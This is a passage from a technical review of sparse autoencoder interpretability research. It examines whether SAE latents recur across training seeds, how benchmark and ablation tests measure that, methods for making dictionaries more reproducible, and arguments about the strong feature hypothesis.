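Many orphan latents are easy to explain. Paulo and Belrose scored explanations of the latents in two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. Latents that recurred in more of their nine SAEs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of the latents found in only one SAE also scored well. The table gives some of the pairs that one-to-one matching produced, with the explanation scores in brackets:

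| Average cosine | Latent from the first seed | Its partner from the second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other common words in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words between clauses (0.46) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation (0.49) |
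| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

These are extreme cases, because Paulo and Belrose picked the pairs below 0.7 with the highest score in the first SAE and the lowest in the second. They conclude that a single training run probably misses many interpretable features. A failed match is weak evidence for that, since the second SAE might cover the same text with several latents. All three orphans in the table respond to legal writing, which two dictionaries could easily divide in different ways.

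A good explanation also doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model has learned. Explanations could score well even in the control that Gerasimov and colleagues ran on a randomly initialized GPT-2, where stability collapsed. They cite a similar earlier result from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025). This is probably because even an untrained network turns each word into its own vector, so a latent can fire on a particular word or group of words. An explanation that names those words then scores well because it correctly predicts when the latent fires.

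The scoring test may also have been too easy. By their own description, Gerasimov and colleagues tested each explanation on 14 passages, 12 chosen by the latent's activations and two at random. A judge that always answered "active" would therefore score about 0.86, so it is less impressive than it sounds that about 1,000 of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents scored above 0.7. The comparison between the groups is more informative. The share with a perfect score was 4.5 times as large among stable latents as among unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose avoided the imbalance by using an evenly split test.

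### Comparing latents by what their removal does

Two latents from different seeds could point in similar directions and still do different things to the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a vector for each patch. Li removed a latent from one SAE by subtracting its contribution from the network's real activations and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. He then did the same with its one-to-one match from an SAE trained with another seed, which gave $\delta'$. The output error for the pair is

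$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match whose removal has the same effect at half the size only just passes. If the two effects are equally large, they need a cosine of at least 0.875.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched every sampled latent with its partner in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. In the table, a close pair is one whose encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7:

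| Network and layer | Latents | Active per token | Close pairs | Pairs that pass | Share of close pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) | 89% |

The two DINOv2 rows differ in both layer and width. At layer 11 with 6,144 latents, a setting Li used to develop the test, 41% of pairs passed. Moving from layer 6 to layer 11 therefore accounts for about half of the difference between 12% and 70%, and halving the width for the other half. The number of active latents may also contribute, since the SAEs at layer 6 are by far the densest.

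A pair is very unlikely to pass by chance. Li trained control SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed when the second latent came from one of these. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

High explained variance on its own is poor evidence that a dictionary has found meaningful directions, because an encoder that can use enough random directions can rebuild most of an activation. The control SAEs, whose directions were random, left 11% to 19% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5% to 11% for the trained SAEs, although they used two to five times as many active latents.

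### What decoder cosine misses

At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 close pairs fail, so latents can recur by the usual standard without having the same effect. Li explains most such failures with an error measured at the layer where he removes the latents, before the rest of the network runs. For two latents with decoder vectors of length one, it is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations over all the image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall sizes of those activations. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. An error of at most 0.25 therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87.

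So a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot pass at this layer, even if the two latents fire in perfect proportion. The threshold that Gerasimov's group and others use to decide whether a latent reappears is much looser than the one two latents must meet to be interchangeable. In Lim's study of Pythia-70m, the activations of stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their best matches. This correlation is close to $\rho$ for latents that rarely fire, so a typical pair would need a decoder cosine of about 0.96 to pass.

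Li reached the same value from the data. A rule that predicts a pass when the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71 was wrong on only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The encoder condition is necessary, because when Li copied the SAEs, keeping the decoder directions but reassigning the encoder vectors among the latents, none of the 640 pairs passed even though every pair had a decoder cosine of 1.

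Predicting a pass from the error at the layer did better, with 23 to 34 mistakes. One of these mistakes persisted on images Li had not used before. That pair had an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, so the later layers responded differently to two nearly identical edits. Such cases were rare, but they could be detected only by running the rest of the network.

These results come from two vision networks and from SAEs trained on 4,000 images, so the pass rates don't apply to GPT-2 or Pythia. The geometric formula still applies, because it holds for any SAE whose decoder vectors have length one.

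### Effects without a counterpart or a name

A latent can affect the output without recurring. Li sampled 640 latents at DINOv2's layer 6, and removing any one of them measurably changed the network's output, though the weakest changed it by only about 0.1% of the output's length. Yet four-fifths of the pairs at that layer were not close. Across the three settings in the table, no pair that fell short of the close standard passed.

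An orphan's content could be spread over several latents in the other SAE, and one-to-one matching would miss it. Li therefore also tried to reproduce each latent's contribution with a weighted sum of all the latents' contributions in the second SAE, with the weights fitted on separate images. This worked for at most 11 of the pairs that were not close in any setting, so splitting is not the main reason they fail.

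Different choices of basis could still explain the failures. In the earlier example of hours arranged in a plane, one SAE reconstructs the point at 60 degrees from two latents and the other reconstructs it from one. Both reconstructions are exact, but no fixed weighting of the second SAE's latents matches what a single latent of the first adds at every hour. Li's test compares individual latents, so two dictionaries would fail it even if the latents in each together describe the plane equally well.

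Some latents have reproducible effects but no obvious meaning. Li tried to name latents using the object labels in COCO, a collection of annotated photographs. A latent received a name if one object category accounted for at least half of its activity and the same name held on new images. In the setting with 3,072 latents, only 50 of the 640 sampled latents qualified, while 368 passed the test for a reproducible effect with their partners in all four other SAEs. At least 318 latents therefore had no name even though their effects survived a change of seed. COCO labels only cover whole objects, so a person may well recognise a texture or part of an object in some of the unnamed latents.

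Patil and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a latent's causal role can be stable while the latents themselves change. They studied small networks that learn to solve differential equations, such as those for heat flow, and trained three SAEs on each. After one-to-one matching, the decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.35, and about 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. The dictionaries barely agreed, since a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with its nearest neighbour among 512 latents in 128 dimensions. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of a temperature curve, they then removed the latent that tracked it best. They report that the effect of removal was concentrated in a small part of the equation's space and time domain, and that this concentration was stable across seeds.

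The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The stability claim is about different seeds of the equation-solving network, and the removal experiments use latents from one SAE per network, so they don't test what happens when only the SAE's seed changes. Patil and colleagues put the spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads they print, which also include differences between physical quantities, range from 0.11 to 0.33.

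The causal measure also adds less than it appears to. They remove latents from the last hidden layer, and the output is a linear function of that layer. Removing latent $k$ therefore changes the output by

$$\Delta u = f_k\,(W_{out}\,w_k)$$

where $W_{out}$ holds the weights of the output layer. The term in brackets is the same everywhere, so the effect is large exactly where the latent's activation is large. A concentrated effect shows only that the latent fires in a small region. Removing a latent from an earlier layer, as Li did, tests more, because the rest of the network can amplify the change or cancel it.

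### Benchmark scores settle before the latents do

A whole dictionary can also perform well before its latents become reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction came close to the 500-million-token reference while few latents had a strict match in that reference. Most scores on SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, also approached the reference early or fluctuated as the data grew.

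The table gives some of the scores for a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on the same model. This SAE is unusually dense, with about 1,300 active latents per token. The last column comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which ran each test five times on one fixed Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer of the same model to see how much the score varied by chance.

| Score | 5 million tokens | 50 million | 500 million | Smallest reliable difference |
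|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.995 | |
| Automated interpretation | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.016 |
| Predicting a property of the text from one latent | 0.756 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.035 |
| Changing one fact about an entity and leaving others alone | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.641 | 0.004 |

With a hundred times more data, the explanation score changed no more than chance could explain, prediction of text properties from a single latent improved, and targeted edits became slightly worse. But in a second, somewhat sparser ReLU SAE, the explanation score rose from 0.696 to 0.734 with more data. The thresholds for chance are also too lenient for this comparison, because they account for the randomness of the tests but not for differences between training runs.

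The scores may hardly move because the small-data SAEs are as useful as the reference, or because the tests are not sensitive enough to tell them apart. Chanin gives reason to suspect the second explanation for several of the tests. He trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished differences between the variants from random variation with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

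Two of the tests failed more seriously. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on deliberately skewed data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and checks whether removing latents for the irrelevant attribute removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation resembles the test of clean concept removal that Leask and colleagues ran on their GPT-2 SAEs. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal also ranked SAEs in the wrong order on synthetic data with known true directions when he removed many latents.

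Ghosh and colleagues' finding is therefore secure for reconstruction, which Chanin found to be the clearest measure, but uncertain for tests that involve removing latents. The same doubt applies to Leask and colleagues' result that wider dictionaries are worse at removing one concept cleanly.

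## Methods that make dictionaries more reproducible

When several dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, the usual loss barely favors one over another. To make runs agree, researchers have to add something that favors one dictionary. Most of the methods below raise agreement between seeds, but usually with worse reconstruction or more computation. Whether the dictionary the runs agree on is more informative about the model depends on what researchers added.

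### Restricting what a latent can be

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, work on vision models and tie every decoder direction to the training data. A direction must lie in the convex hull of the activations, so it is a weighted average of real activations $x_n$:

$$w_i = \sum_n c_{in}\,x_n, \qquad c_{in} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_n c_{in} = 1$$

An ordinary SAE can learn a direction in which no activation points if that direction is useful in combination with other latents. Constraining the SAE to exclude such directions leaves fewer dictionaries that different seeds could produce. Nelson and colleagues report that this constraint improved the cosine agreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

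The constraint can also prevent the SAE from learning the model's own directions. In the earlier example of a model with separate directions for "dog" and "labrador", every activation with a labrador component also has a dog component. No average of activations points along "labrador" alone, so the SAE has to learn a mixture. SAEs trained with different seeds might all learn the same mixture, even though the model represents the two concepts separately.

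Weight regularisation is a milder restriction. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

$$\lambda_w\left(\|W^{enc}\|^2 + \|W^{dec}\|^2\right)$$

In their language-model experiments, the decoder directions have length one, so the second term is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. The penalty can remove arbitrary variation in the encoder weights. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black. An encoder weight on such a pixel never affects the output, so without a penalty it keeps its random starting value. Among all encoder vectors that give the same outputs on the data, exactly one is shortest, and the penalty favours it.

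This may explain part of what Jedryszek and Crook found on MNIST, a collection of such pictures. Without the penalty, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another seed's dictionary, but only 1.7% met the strict criterion for being shared, which also requires the encoders to agree. With the penalty, decoder matches fell slightly, to 43%, while the percentage of live latents that met the strict criterion rose to 22.5%.

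With the penalty, the strictly shared proportion of live latents on Pythia-70M rose from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds. However, about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at $k = 40$. The shared 35% is therefore about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The baseline of under 2% is also unusually low. Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable on a version of the same model, though at $k = 64$ and with a narrower dictionary and a looser criterion. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not train one to check.

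They also tested steering by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations and using a judge model to check whether the output moved towards the expected concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty. But 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid explanation and were left out. Counting those as failures would lower its rate to 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing how the loss measures error. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so they may lie along directions in which activations vary little and the squared error hardly counts. With $r$ as the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, they trained on

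$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the loss is the ordinary squared error, and at $\alpha = 1$ it gives much more weight to errors along low-variance directions. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce instability, but explained variance fell substantially, partly because it is based on the ordinary squared error, which the loss no longer minimises.

### Using several runs at once

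Mutual feature regularisation, an early method, trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar latents, on the reasoning that a latent found by several runs is more likely to be real. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* on synthetic activations with 512 features in 256 dimensions, 36 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct settings for this data, 512 latents and $k = 36$. Nobody knows the correct values for a language model.

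If two runs find the same latent independently, that is a reason to trust it. If the loss rewards them for matching, they may settle on any direction that both can use, so their agreement no longer provides the evidence that the method relies on.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, leave each run alone and combine the results. In naive bagging, they train SAEs from different seeds and average their reconstructions. This is equivalent to joining the dictionaries into one and dividing every activation by the number of SAEs. In boosting, they train the SAEs in sequence, each on the error that the previous ones left, and add up the reconstructions. They compared ensembles of eight with a single SAE that had as many latents as the whole ensemble:

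| Language model | Measure | One wide SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Stability | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| | Explained variance | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | Stability | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| | Explained variance | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stability | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| | Explained variance | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |

Stability here is each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in four repeat runs, averaged over latents. This measure favours bagging because each repeat run of an ensemble contains eight dictionaries, so a latent can be matched against 32 dictionaries, compared with four for a latent in a single SAE. A latent that reappears in 20% of dictionaries would have a match in at least one of four 59% of the time, and in at least one of 32 almost always. The wide SAE is also a weak baseline, because Gadgil and colleagues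 gave it a sparsity comparable to the ensemble's combined total, and dictionaries with many active latents tend to be less reproducible. They report that the ensembles were also more stable than a single ordinary SAE, but the ensembles had more dictionaries to match against in that comparison too.

Ensembles take several times as much compute to train as a single SAE, and the members of a boosted ensemble cannot be trained in parallel. A bagged ensemble can also contain many near-copies of the same latent, one from each seed that found it, and removing a concept then requires removing every copy. In a test of removing gender bias from a profession classifier, bagging scored 0.021 for professors and nurses, compared with 0.047 for the wide SAE and 0.066 for boosting. All three scores are low, since 1 is full success.

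### Pooling the latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues also combine seeds, but they remove the copies and keep only the latents that recur. Their procedure has nine steps, with $S$ source SAEs of $F = 16{,}384$ latents each:

```
1  train S SAEs that differ only in their seed
2  start with an empty pool U
3  for each SAE s = 1 to S, and each latent i = 1 to F:
4      let c be the decoder direction of latent i in SAE s
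5      if cos(c, u) < 0.7 for every u in U, add c to U
6  for each u in U, let p(u) be its reappearance rate among the S SAEs
7  keep the F directions with the highest p(u)
8  initialise a new SAE from them
9  train the new SAE on about 2 million tokens
```

Lines 1 to 5 build a pool of latents without duplicates. The first SAE contributes almost all of its latents, and later SAEs add only directions that the pool does not yet cover. Line 5 uses the threshold from the matching experiments, so it leaves out any latent that those experiments would count as a reappearance of one already in the pool.

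The result depends on the order of the latents. For example, three directions in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees have a cosine of 0.77 between neighbours and 0.17 between the outer two. If the 0-degree direction comes first, the pool keeps it and the 80-degree one, but if the 40-degree direction comes first, the pool keeps only that one. The rule can also discard latents with different meanings. A latent halfway between "dog" and "labrador" has a cosine of 0.707 with "dog", so line 5 removes it as a duplicate if "dog" is already in the pool.

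Line 7 selects the $F$ most common directions in the pool. To show that this choice matters, Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from the $F$ least common directions and from a uniform sample of the pool. After the brief training in line 9, the SAE built from the most common directions explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The SAE built from the least common directions did worse than one that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens. Few source SAEs are needed, because with only four, the selection consisted mostly of latents with high reappearance rates.

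The step in line 9 is short, given that each source SAE trains on 1 billion tokens, but it causes the drift towards less common directions described earlier, which partly undoes line 7.

On SAEBench, the pooled SAE had a higher explanation score than the ordinary one (0.850 against 0.818) and predicted text properties slightly better from a single latent (0.673 against 0.656). It scored slightly lower on removing spurious correlations (0.258 against 0.269) and on targeted probe perturbation (0.090 against 0.107). Only the difference in explanation score is larger than the chance variation Chanin measured for these tests, and he measured it on another model.

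Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that stability and explained variance need not trade off, but they claim this only for the pooling procedure, not for any single training run. The procedure also needs extra compute to train the source SAEs. Their measure of success is close to the selection rule, since the new latents recur in ordinary SAEs largely because line 7 of the procedure selects latents that do. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and match their latents.

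### Nesting one dictionary inside another

In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents form a small dictionary, those and some more form a larger one, and so on. As Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, write it, the loss is

$$\sum_{\ell \in M} p(\ell)\,\|x - D\Lambda_\ell f(x)\|^2$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $M$ is a short list of sizes, $\Lambda_\ell$ sets every activation after the first $\ell$ to zero, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight on each size. The activations are the same for every size, so a latent in the small dictionary can't behave differently when the rest are present.

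This removes the tie that leaves a child's direction undetermined in a TopK SAE when the child occurs only with its parent. Suppose the parent latent points along $a_p$ and belongs to the small dictionary, while the child does not. The small dictionary has to reconstruct $x = z_p a_p + z_c a_c$ from the parent alone. If $\rho$ is the cosine between $a_p$ and $a_c$, the best activation for the parent is $z_p + \rho z_c$, which leaves

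$$z_c\,(a_c - \rho\,a_p)$$

for the child latent. Only one child direction now fits, and it is perpendicular to the parent. The nested loss therefore selects the perpendicular version even if the model's own direction for the child is not perpendicular. If the true cosine between "labrador" and "dog" were 0.5, every seed could agree on a "labrador" latent whose cosine with the true direction is 0.87.

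A Matryoshka SAE still treats the latents within each group as interchangeable. Wang and colleagues fix the order of all the latents with an ordered SAE, which trains every prefix of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. They prove that if the activations are exact sparse sums of the true directions and the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, the best ordered SAE recovers those directions in order of how often they occur.

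The theorem assumes that the dictionary is already unique up to reordering under the spark condition, so it adds only a fixed order, which matching procedures ignore. The ordering claim also needs an unstated assumption. Suppose one feature is active on 20% of inputs with strength 1, and another, perpendicular to it, is active on 10% with strength 3. Leaving out the first adds 0.2 to the average squared error and leaving out the second adds 0.9, so the loss puts the rarer feature first.

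On real models, the gains are confined to the early latents. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They measured stability, the average cosine after one-to-one matching, and orderedness, the rank correlation between the positions of matched latents. Ordered SAEs reached an orderedness of almost 0.8, higher than that of the Matryoshka SAEs. Their stability was higher for the first latents, but it dropped below that of one Matryoshka design between the 1,024th and 2,048th latents, and their average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. On Pythia-70M, the crossover came at about the 128th latent. Ordered SAEs also had slightly worse reconstruction, and they take more compute to train because the loss covers many more prefixes.

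It is also unclear whether Matryoshka SAEs are more reproducible than ordinary ones. On synthetic data, Wang and colleagues found average agreement between seeds of 0.53 to 0.54 for two Matryoshka designs and 0.57 for a plain TopK SAE. HierarchicalTopK provides better evidence for nesting. It nests values of $k$ instead of groups of latents, and it had a much larger share of stable latents than TopK on GPT-2.

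*Tree SAE* (2026) enforces a hierarchy by arranging latents in layers, assigning each child latent to a parent in an earlier layer, and setting the child's activation to zero whenever the parent is inactive. The loss trains each layer, together with the layers before it, to reconstruct the model's activation. During training, the method periodically reassigns dead child latents. Each parent has a capacity $C_p$, defined as the total loss on inputs where it is active. The next free child goes to the parent with the largest $C_p/(k_p+1)$, where $k_p$ is the number of children it already has. With capacities of 12, 6 and 3 and four free children, the first parent gets three, the second gets one and the third gets none.

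On GPT-2 Small, tree SAEs contained more parent and child pairs with related meanings than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than either. Many latents died because a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training signal. Some pairs were still unrelated in meaning because the gate requires only that the parent fire whenever the child does. The main experiments do not compare seeds, so the claim that tree SAEs are more reproducible rests on the argument about ties, not on a measurement.

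### Building the objective for a single answer

Nelson and colleagues change the SAE to meet the conditions under which a sparse dictionary is identifiable. Their iSAE makes two changes to a TopK SAE, and a variant adds a third.

AbsTopK keeps the $k$ activations that are largest in absolute value, so a latent's activation can be negative. One latent can then represent both directions along an axis, so the dictionary doesn't need pairs of opposite directions, which violate the spark condition.

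A penalty discourages similar directions among latents that are likely to be active together. For each input, let $S$ be the $2k$ latents with the largest encoder outputs. The penalty is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|} - 1 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \ne j}} \cos(w_i, w_j)^2$$

where $G_S$ is the table of cosines between their decoder directions. It is zero when the directions in $S$ are all perpendicular. Training has to check only the combinations that inputs produce.

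The third change replaces the single-layer encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps.

They prove that, under the conditions described earlier, two such SAEs must have nearly the same directions and activations, up to order and sign. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about how varied the activations must be was too weak, so they replaced it. The theorem also assumes that any two latents can occur on separate inputs that share no active latent. A strict parent and child can't meet this condition, because every input that activates the child also activates the parent. The guarantee doesn't cover the hierarchies that cause problems elsewhere.

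Nelson and colleagues tested each change in turn. Code overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in either:

| Data | Measure | TopK | AbsTopK | iSAE | iSAE with five-step encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | Dictionary cosine | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | Dictionary cosine | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
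| | Code overlap | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| | Mean squared error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.148 |
| DINOv2 | Dictionary cosine | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| | Code overlap | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| | Mean squared error | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.191 |

On synthetic data the full method is almost perfectly reproducible. On real activations it reconstructs best but is less reproducible than the TopK baseline. The largest gain on Pythia comes from AbsTopK alone. With 40 active latents, a code overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of them, and an overlap of 0.63 means they share about 31. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining disagreement is largely an optimisation problem, though they also mention that their dictionaries may be too small. The five-step encoder took about five hours to train on Pythia, compared with four for TopK.

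The synthetic result is partly due to the data suiting the method. Nelson and colleagues drew the true activations from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. Such data suit an SAE that allows negative activations, but not an ordinary TopK SAE. Activations in real models may not be distributed this way.

### Agreement that researchers impose and agreement they discover

Fixing the decoder to the same random directions in every run and training only the encoder would make an SAE's dictionary perfectly reproducible. The dictionary would be the same even for different models. Reasonable reconstruction would not show that the directions were learned, since Li's control SAEs with random decoder directions still captured most of the variance in two vision networks.

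Something close to this happened by accident when Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs from the same seed on different text collections, the Pile and Dolma. The average stability was 0.8 and the orderedness was close to 1, both much higher than for pairs with different seeds. They suspect that the later latents hardly move from their starting weights, and a comparison of the trained SAEs with their initial state supports this. If so, much of the agreement would come from the shared starting weights.

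Independent seeds rule out that explanation, but SAEs trained from them can still share mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, with 100 known directions in 80 dimensions, the plain TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with one another and only 0.48 with the true directions. For both Matryoshka designs, agreement between runs was also higher than agreement with the true directions. The ordered SAE, however, averaged 0.66 between seeds and 0.81 with the true directions. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test, agreement between runs tracked how well they recovered the true features, so the relationship depends on the set-up.

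When a constraint makes dictionaries agree across runs, that agreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the constraint matches how the model represents things. AbsTopK treats opposite directions as two ends of one latent. This suits a model that represents positive and negative sentiment, for instance, as opposite directions. But in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the features that shared an axis were unrelated, and they pointed in opposite directions because that saved space. An SAE with signed latents would merge each such pair into one latent in every run. The higher agreement on Pythia is compatible with either case.

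Nested losses also rest on the assumptions that broad features deserve latents of their own and that specific features add something perpendicular. Wang and colleagues say that their ordered objective "effectively selects a canonical basis", but "canonical" here means only unique, not complete or atomic. They also concede that if the imposed order is wrong, the method can suppress equally valid alternative bases.

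Pooling trains the source SAEs independently, then keeps the latents that recur among them. Researchers observe this recurrence in the source runs, and selecting for it makes the final dictionary more uniform but adds no further evidence about the model. The source runs also carry assumptions, since every SAE has a sparsity rule that favours some dictionaries over others. Comparing methods with different rules would be a better check. If a nested SAE and an SAE with a weight penalty found the same latent, neither rule alone would explain it. Researchers can also repeat a method on a randomly initialised network, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for TopK. If agreement stayed equally high there, it would depend little on what the model had learned.

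Song and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't establish correctness, but argue that it is necessary for correctness, because two dictionaries that both contained the model's true features would have to match. Nelson and colleagues similarly call stability between runs a "bare minimum", since poor agreement implies that at least one run has failed to recover the truth. They add that better agreement does not show that an SAE has recovered a particular set of true concepts, or that it would remain stable on other data.

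That argument fails in two cases described earlier. Two dictionaries with spare latents can each recover the true directions and still match poorly, and a plane without preferred axes has no single true set of directions. Forcing two dictionaries to agree on such a plane would make them easier to compare but no more accurate.

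## What the evidence implies about the model's own units

SAEs trained on one frozen language model return different dictionaries when the seed or the width changes. This could mean that the model has no canonical units, or that it has them and SAEs fail to find them.

Disagreement between sparse autoencoder runs can't by itself show whether the model has true directions, because it arises in either case. Agreement isn't decisive either, since runs of one method can share a mistake.

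A model may also have preferred directions for some of what it represents and none for the rest. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, about half of the latents recur under nearly every seed and about a tenth under almost none. We would expect something like this from such a model, but a model with preferred directions for everything it represents would look similar if SAEs found only the easier directions.

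### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers rarely state in full the belief that a complete list exists. Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, spelled it out in order to criticise it. Lewis Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the post in a personal capacity. He divides the belief into two claims:

- The strong linear representation hypothesis: a network represents everything as directions in its activation space, and manipulating these directions, which he calls atoms, is all that it does. (The weak version claims only that networks represent some things this way.)
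- The monosemanticity assumption: each atom has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

If both are true, a long enough list of atoms describes the model completely, as Olah's safety argument requires.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that Elhage's group gave theoretical reasons to expect sparse directions in superposition, and SAEs then found many directions that people could interpret. Smith calls this "quite great science" and accepts that some directions, such as one for refusing requests, robustly control a model's behaviour. He argues that such successes support only the weak version, because finding many things that fit a theory doesn't show that everything fits it.

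Smith gives several reasons to doubt the rest. A loop in a computer program has a counter, which does a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network may have similar variables, which nobody could identify by reading the passages on which they fire. A latent's role can also depend on context. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but the examples that activated them most strongly across a whole corpus suggested something more specific.

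Another objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it explicitly. A chess program may always move its knights legally because of many overlapping heuristics, even though no component represents the rule. Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that looked up every rule would need another rule for applying each one. A sparse autoencoder would miss this knowledge however wide its dictionary was.

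One commenter on the post doubted that existing techniques could show whether the hypothesis is false or is true but has atoms that people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't break down into single directions would be evidence against the hypothesis. He pointed to work by Engels and colleagues (2024), who found features that need more than one dimension. In GPT-2, for example, a cluster of latents represents the days of the week as a circle. Defenders could broaden the definition of "feature" to include such cases, but that would make the hypothesis harder to test.

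Smith also noted that the strong version seems to predict that a wide or well-tuned enough SAE would converge on the true features. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Song has since found some in synthetic data, where TopK SAEs with the right width and $k$ recovered the true directions almost perfectly. For a language model, nobody knows what the right values are or whether they exist.

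In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks one argument was always enough to refute versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity, namely that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept.

This counts against treating a latent's label as an explanation of how the model understands something. It counts less against the claim that a layer writes its results as a sparse sum of directions for later layers to read, since that claim doesn't require a direction to understand anything. Smith finds this second claim more defensible because it leaves open what the directions mean, though he is still sceptical of it.

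### Atoms defined by economy

Peng and colleagues defend a version of this kind. They define atoms by how economically they describe the model's representations, and nothing in the definition requires people to understand them. Let $f(x)$ be the representation of a text $x$, and suppose that

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

exactly, for every $x$. The $M$ columns of $A$ are the atoms' directions, and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries, none of them negative. The directions must also satisfy $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, so different sparse codes always give different representations.

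They prove that no other exact dictionary is as economical as $A$. Any dictionary that describes $f$ exactly needs at least $K$ active entries on some input, and at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ entries. An exact dictionary with $M$ entries and at most $K$ active must be $A$ itself, up to order. If such atoms exist, the model does have a privileged list, for a reason that doesn't depend on any training run.

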